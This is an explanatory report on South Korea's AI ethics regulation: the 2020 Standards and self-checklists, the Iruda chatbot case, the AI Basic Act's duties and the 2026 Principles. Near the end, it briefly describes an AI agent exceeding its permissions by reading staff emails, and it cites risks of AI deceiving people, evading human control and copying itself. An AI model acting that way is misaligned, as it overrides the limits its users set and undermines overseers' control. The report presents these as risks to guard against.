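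An assessor can apply the Standards to only part of Scatter Lab's work on Iruda. The company began using the messages for the chatbot in February 2020, ten months before the Standards existed, and only the law applied to its work during those months. The Standards cover the weeks when the chatbot was online.

Users also sued Scatter Lab, and in 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ordered the company to pay some of the plaintiffs between 100,000 and 400,000 won each.

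The company tried again with a pilot version, Iruda 2.0. On 8 June 2022 it presented its improvements to the government's AI ethics policy forum, along with a draft chatbot ethics checklist that it intended to follow, as Cha reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum*. The contribution was useful because few companies had more experience of how a chatbot could fail. Scatter Lab also belonged to the new technology committee of the Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization (KISO), an industry body. In September 2023, KISO published the first chatbot ethics guideline from a private body in South Korea (KISO, 2023). Its members, including the technology companies Naver and Kakao, apply it voluntarily.

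### Do the checklists work?

There appears to be no public data on how many organisations have completed the self-checklist or whether their systems improved. Most of the available evidence comes from official events. At the meeting in May 2023, TTA described the use of guidebooks for public services, medicine and self-driving cars, and the head of Genesis Lab, the start-up that hosted the meeting, reported on applying the guidebook. The Asia Business Daily gives no figures for this use. These accounts show that some companies used the tools, but not how common this was, because companies that ignored the tools had little reason to attend.

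So and Ahn (2022), in *A Study on the Artificial Intelligence Ethics Measurement indicators*, found that nobody had yet defined indicators that could clearly verify AI ethics. They collected 82 candidate indicators in interviews with experts, narrowed them to 43 through an expert survey, and kept 40 after questioning 55 people who worked in the field or followed it. The final 40 included none of the seven candidates for public good. This is partly because the study was about protecting personal rights and property, but the result still suggests that a checklist with the same number of questions for each requirement would produce much firmer answers for privacy than for public good.

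The main objection to the checklists is that nobody verifies the answers. An organisation has an interest in a good result, and its staff may not want to delay a launch. Even an honest company can answer wrongly. In the Iruda case, Scatter Lab treated a login as consent. Staff who believe that a login is consent will tick "yes" beside the question about consent and think they have told the truth.

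Self-checking is cheap, however, and a start-up can do it months before an outside auditor would have anything to examine. It is best at catching oversights, since a team with no plan for deleting data will notice the blank space on the form. It is poor at catching wishful thinking and legal mistakes.

The government recognised from the start that self-checking was not enough. Its May 2021 strategy provided for companies or third parties to verify systems against the guidebook, and for industry associations to certify those that passed. Public bodies might then favour certified products when buying. The government also considered state certification for medicine, transport and other fields where a failure can injure people. The plan would have answered much of the objection to self-checking, but certification by the associations was voluntary, so the companies that most needed it could choose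 not to seek it.

The strategy also shows how easily a verification scheme can misjudge risk. To illustrate how safety checks might vary, the South Korean government placed self-driving cars in a high-risk group and chatbots in a low-risk one. The car needed all five listed checks, while the chatbot needed only one, the exclusion of abnormal data from training. Physical danger justifies part of that difference. But the strategy also cites the chatbot Iruda as one of the reasons for acting, and Iruda harmed people's privacy and dignity, which a scale based on accidents hardly measures.

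An assessor should use a completed checklist as a guide to the evidence, for example by choosing several "yes" answers, including the one where an error would do the most harm, and asking for the documents behind them. In Scatter Lab's case, that would have been the answer on consent, which an assessor could have checked in a few minutes by reading the consent screen.

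## What became of the requirements in law and in the 2026 Principles

The text an assessor should use depends on when the conduct took place and whether the question is ethical or legal. For ethical questions, the 2020 Standards apply to conduct from 23 December 2020 until August 2026, and the 2026 Principles apply to later conduct. Both are voluntary. The legal duties are in the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, and in older laws such as the Personal Information Protection Act.

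### What the AI Basic Act requires

Chapter 4 of the Act, which the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) administers, contains both voluntary ethics measures and binding duties. Article 27 is the legal basis for the national ethics principles. *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, describes Article 28 as the legal basis for private-sector ethics committees. The Act only encourages such committees, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

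Articles 31 to 35 contain the duties closest to the ten requirements. The table follows *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank.

| Closest 2020 requirement | Article | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 31 | Businesses offering high-impact or generative AI | Tell users in advance that the service uses AI; label generated output; make realistic synthetic content easy to recognise |
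| Safety | 32 | Businesses whose systems exceed a set amount of training computation | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the life cycle; monitor incidents; report to the ministry |
| No close match | 33 | Any business providing AI, or products and services that use it | Check in advance whether the AI is high-impact |
| Safety, accountability, transparency | 34 | Businesses offering high-impact AI | Manage risks; plan how to explain results; protect users; provide human oversight; keep records |
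| Human rights | 35 | Businesses offering high-impact AI | Try to assess the effects on basic rights |

High-impact AI means systems that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in fields that the law lists. The list in CSET's translation includes medical devices, police use of biometric data, school assessment, hiring and loans. A conversational chatbot would normally fall outside the list, but it still needs a notice and labels because it is generative AI. A film recommendation service would usually only have to check in advance whether its AI is high-impact.

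The impact assessment is the weakest of these duties, because the law requires businesses only to "endeavor" to carry one out. Businesses do have an incentive to do so, because government agencies that buy high-impact AI must give priority to products that have been assessed.

The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a business to correct them. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the ministry can impose it on a business that omits a required notice or ignores an order, or on a foreign company that fails to appoint a required representative in South Korea. A company without a risk plan for its hiring software would therefore be fined only if it ignored an order to correct the violation. In 2021, Scatter Lab, the maker of Iruda, had to pay more than three times the 30 million won maximum for violating privacy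 law.

The government issued the enforcement decree on 21 January 2026, one day before the Act took effect, and guidelines the day after. Further rules followed in July. The draft decree had provoked a dispute over its narrow scope and delayed penalties. *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Lee, 2025) reported that civic groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while companies feared for their competitiveness. Businesses must still meet their duties under the Act while fines are delayed.

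A more serious weakness is that the duties on notice, labelling and protective measures benefit only *users*. Park (2026) points out in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that only the impact assessment covers people who are affected by a system but do not use it. The ministry widened this gap in its implementing rules by counting organisations that deploy someone else's AI as protected users and shifting their duties to developers and distributors.

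If an employer buys software that rejects job applicants, then on Park's reading of the Act, the supplier has to protect the employer, but the applicant may have no right to a notice. The 2020 transparency requirement had a similar gap. The Presidential Council on National AI Strategy has instructed the ministry to correct these flaws, partly by amending the Act, so this may change.

The applicant may have a better claim under the Personal Information Protection Act. According to *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the Act gives people the right to refuse a fully automated decision, or demand an explanation, when the decision uses personal data and significantly affects their rights or duties. This right doesn't cover certain automated decisions by public authorities. It would also help the woman whose bank confused her with another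 customer, provided that no employee took part in the decision.

### Did the ten requirements shape the law?

There is little evidence that the Act's duties were derived from the ten requirements, although the same ministry was behind both texts and both cover notice, safety and human control. Other sources are more likely to have been the model.

Park traces the regulatory part of the Act to the EU AI Act, which South Korea imitated in a less stringent form. Most of the Korean duties have a counterpart in the EU law. The ministry's leaders asked experts for advice immediately after the European Commission proposed that law in 2021, and Park advised them not to copy it. The term "high-impact AI" came from Canada's Bill C-27, which expired in January 2025. Korean legislators had used the EU term "high-risk" before they merged their bills in November 2024. A commentary from NYCU, a Taiwanese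 university, also compares the Act's definitions and its rules on safety, transparency and reporting with the EU and Canadian texts.

Park is not a neutral source, having argued publicly against the EU model and led the drafting of proposals to amend the Act. However, the change of term and the matching provisions are easy to check.

The Act developed directly from earlier Korean bills. After the ministry had prepared a draft, legislators proposed eleven bills, the first in July 2021. None became law before the parliamentary term ended in 2024. Legislators proposed nineteen more in the next term, and a committee combined these into the Act.

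The plan for a basic law is also older than the 2020 Standards. The December 2019 strategy already called for one, and the South Korean government drew on a year of discussion for the legislative roadmap it issued the day after the Standards. The Standards and the Act are therefore better understood as separate products of one strategy. That strategy included allowing technology first and regulating it later, which is consistent with the warning against restricting industry in the preface of the Standards. The ministry also tried to write this approach into the Act, but the National Assembly removed it after civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected.

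The one hint of a closer connection is that in August 2021 the Business Software Alliance, an industry group representing Microsoft and others, urged the Korean government to be cautious about turning ethical principles into legal rules. Some companies evidently worried that the bill might do so. This does not show that officials took any particular duty from the ten requirements. If they had used the list as a template, Articles 31 to 35 would probably include a duty on bias, and they do not.

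The influence of the 2020 Standards is well documented only for the principles issued under Article 27. 정 (2026) reported in *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시* that these principles carry on the 2020 Standards and adapt them to newer technology and the Act.

### How the government wrote the 2026 Principles

The ministry and KISDI worked with an advisory committee of nine experts and a drafting group of eight from December 2025 to April 2026. They presented a draft on 28 May and, as Digital Today reported, took comments from the next day until 8 July. The public had 41 days to comment, compared with 18 in 2020.

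The first draft's three values were human dignity, the common good of society, and the trustworthiness of technology. Its six principles were human autonomy, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, sustainability, safety, and transparency. Accountability, one of the ten requirements of 2020, was not a separate principle.

According to 최 (2026), in *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점*, the ministry received 116 written comments and restored accountability in response. In the second draft, sustainability replaced the trustworthiness of technology as a value. Human-centredness replaced human autonomy, and reliability was added, bringing the number of principles to seven.

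The ministry and KISDI held a public debate on the second draft on 14 August. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, said there that participation and discussion mattered more than the content. But the final text is dated 21 August, so the drafters had only a week to use what they heard. A meeting of science and technology ministers adopted the text, and the ministry announced it on 24 August.

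### Where each of the ten requirements went

The South Korean government divided the final text into values, which are aims for society, and principles, which everyone involved with AI should put into practice. The table compares this text with the ten requirements.

| 2020 requirement | Place in the 2026 Principles | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Value of human dignity | Becomes an aim, without a principle of its own |
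| Privacy protection | Privacy protection | Firm limits on the purpose and extent of data use; respect for people's control over their own data |
| Respect for diversity | Fairness and inclusiveness | Preventing bias and widening access now require only effort |
| No harm | Safety, accountability | Names mental health and property; adds redress |
| Public good | Value of the common good | Education moves to the explanatory notes |
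| Solidarity | Values of sustainability and the common good; fairness and inclusiveness | Future generations and international cooperation become aims; participation stays among the principles |
| Data management | Privacy protection; fairness and inclusiveness | The limit on purpose covers only personal data; bias in data moves to the notes |
| Accountability | Accountability | Carrying out one's role requires effort; redress is a firm clause |
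| Safety | Safety, human-centredness, reliability | Preventing harm becomes firm; human intervention still requires only effort |
| Transparency | Transparency | Notice goes to everyone with a stake; sharing the level of risk requires only effort |

The 2026 Principles rank human rights higher, as a value, but make them harder to apply. Under the 2020 Standards, an assessor could cite a firm clause against a police force that recorded who attended a lawful demonstration. The 2026 value describes a society in which everyone enjoys dignity and human rights, so the assessor would do better to start from the privacy principle, which rules out using AI for unjust surveillance, and use the value to explain why the breach matters.

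The strength of the wording also changed. Eight of the 20 clauses under the seven principles call only for effort, the same number as among the 22 clauses of 2020, but they cover different topics. Safety had only effort clauses in 2020 and now has only firm ones, while all three clauses on fairness and inclusiveness call for effort. This is a loss for people harmed by a biased system, because a company can answer a complaint by pointing to the tests it ran.

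Of the ten requirements, data management lost the most. It originally limited the purposes for which any kind of data could be used. None of the 2026 Principles sets such a limit for non-personal data or addresses data quality in general.

The 2026 Principles are clearer about who must act. Each clause begins with "AI actors", a term for everyone who takes part in the AI life cycle, and the explanatory notes list separate roles for suppliers, users, and government and society. The Principles also define a group of people whom AI may affect even if they never use it. Under the notes, suppliers should tell these people when AI plays a part in a decision. A rejected job applicant therefore has a stronger claim to notice under the voluntary Principles than under the binding Act, at least on Park's reading of the Act.

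### What is new in the 2026 Principles

The most important addition is redress. When something goes wrong, those involved must establish who is responsible and ensure that the injured person gets practical relief. The notes call for a procedure for people to ask for help quickly. Under transparency, they also call for explanations that let people contest an important decision or request a review. The bank could no longer claim to have followed the national ethics text if it refused to hear its customer's complaint.

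Responsibility also grows with influence, so a company with a lot of data, staff and market power should examine its effects on society more widely than a start-up. This makes sense, but the text doesn't define how to measure influence, so a medium-sized company can argue that the clause is meant for larger ones.

Other additions address four smaller gaps in the 2020 list. Suppliers and users should guard against over-reliance, such as a doctor no longer checking a diagnostic system's answers, and prepare for outside attacks. They must also set a minimum level of performance for the system's purpose and maintain it under the intended conditions. The environment is included only under the value of sustainability.

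The clause on permissions, which reflects a change in the technology, calls for efforts to keep AI within its intended purpose and the access it has been given. For example, if a company allows an AI agent to read invoices and the agent opens staff emails to settle a disputed payment, it has exceeded its permissions even if the payment is correct. According to the notes, the supplier should have limited the agent's access and set up a way to detect the breach, and the user should stop relying on the agent and report the problem.

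The 2020 Standards describe AI as a tool. The notes to the 2026 Principles describe AI used as more than a tool that follows instructions, and list risks that may grow with its autonomy: deliberately deceiving people, evading human control, and copying and spreading itself. The notes place these risks under the safety clause on harm to society, alongside large-scale disinformation, cyberattacks and biological threats. They call for ways to prevent, limit and respond to such risks in proportion to their likelihood and effect. The notes cannot extend the principles or add duties, so an assessor should cite the safety clause itself and use the notes to show which dangers it covers.

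### The objections of August 2026

At the 14 August debate held by the Ministry of Science and ICT and KISDI, civic groups asked for firmer rights, and companies asked for clearer instructions. Hong Yun-hui, head of the non-profit Muui, welcomed a stronger view of disabled people as citizens with rights. But Hong thought "inclusiveness" could sound like charity and wanted the text to name accessibility as a principle. The final version kept "inclusiveness" and included access only as something to work towards.

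Civic groups also asked the government to support the collection of data about disabled people and minorities, which private companies have little success in gathering. The data would help employers who can't test their software for bias because they have too few disabled applicants.

Lee Ji-eun of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy called for notice, participation, a right to object, redress, and independent audits inside companies. The final text covers most of this list, partly in the notes, but none of its 20 clauses requires an audit.

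Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at the technology company Kakao, said that companies had been waiting for a national standard. Kim objected to including disclosure of training data under transparency, because it involves copyright and trade secrets, and because the legislative debate was unfinished. Under the final notes, suppliers are still expected to give information about the source and use of protected works. Kim Hyun-ju of the Korea AI and Software Industry Association said that small companies mainly ask whether the rules apply to their service at all. Few can afford a specialist in AI ethics, so the association wanted a detailed commentary and an online advice service.

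Lee Jin-su, a senior AI policy official at the ministry, replied that law is a hard norm and ethics a soft one, and that everyone had a part to play. His reply addresses the fear that the Principles would create new legal duties, but not the civic groups' question of what an injured person could do when a company ignored them.

Choi Kyoung-jin, the Gachon University scholar who pointed to the lack of sanctions, told The Korea Times that industries and companies should develop concrete codes for their own services. Medical systems and chatbots raise ethical problems that are too different for one text to settle. The government took a step toward such codes by making the Principles the common basis for sector guidelines. This could reduce confusion from overlapping guidelines, but the Principles are voluntary, so ministries don't have to withdraw guidelines that conflict with them.

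The National Research Foundation, a public funding body, quickly followed on 7 September 2026 by adopting seven principles of its own with the same names as the national ones. But 박 (2026), in *NRF, 연구관리 행정 업무에 적용할 7개 AI 윤리원칙 제시*, also reported the foundation as saying that it did not yet use AI in its work. Its example shows that the national text is easy to adopt, but not yet whether the text changes decisions.

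The ministry promised a commentary with examples for the second half of 2026, as well as a self-checklist for companies and teaching materials. The commentary and checklist were still plans when it announced the Principles on 24 August. Until they are published, organisations can use the roles in the explanatory notes as a list of questions. The old self-checklist is still useful for privacy and bias, but the requirements it follows do not cover redress, minimum performance or an agent's permissions.
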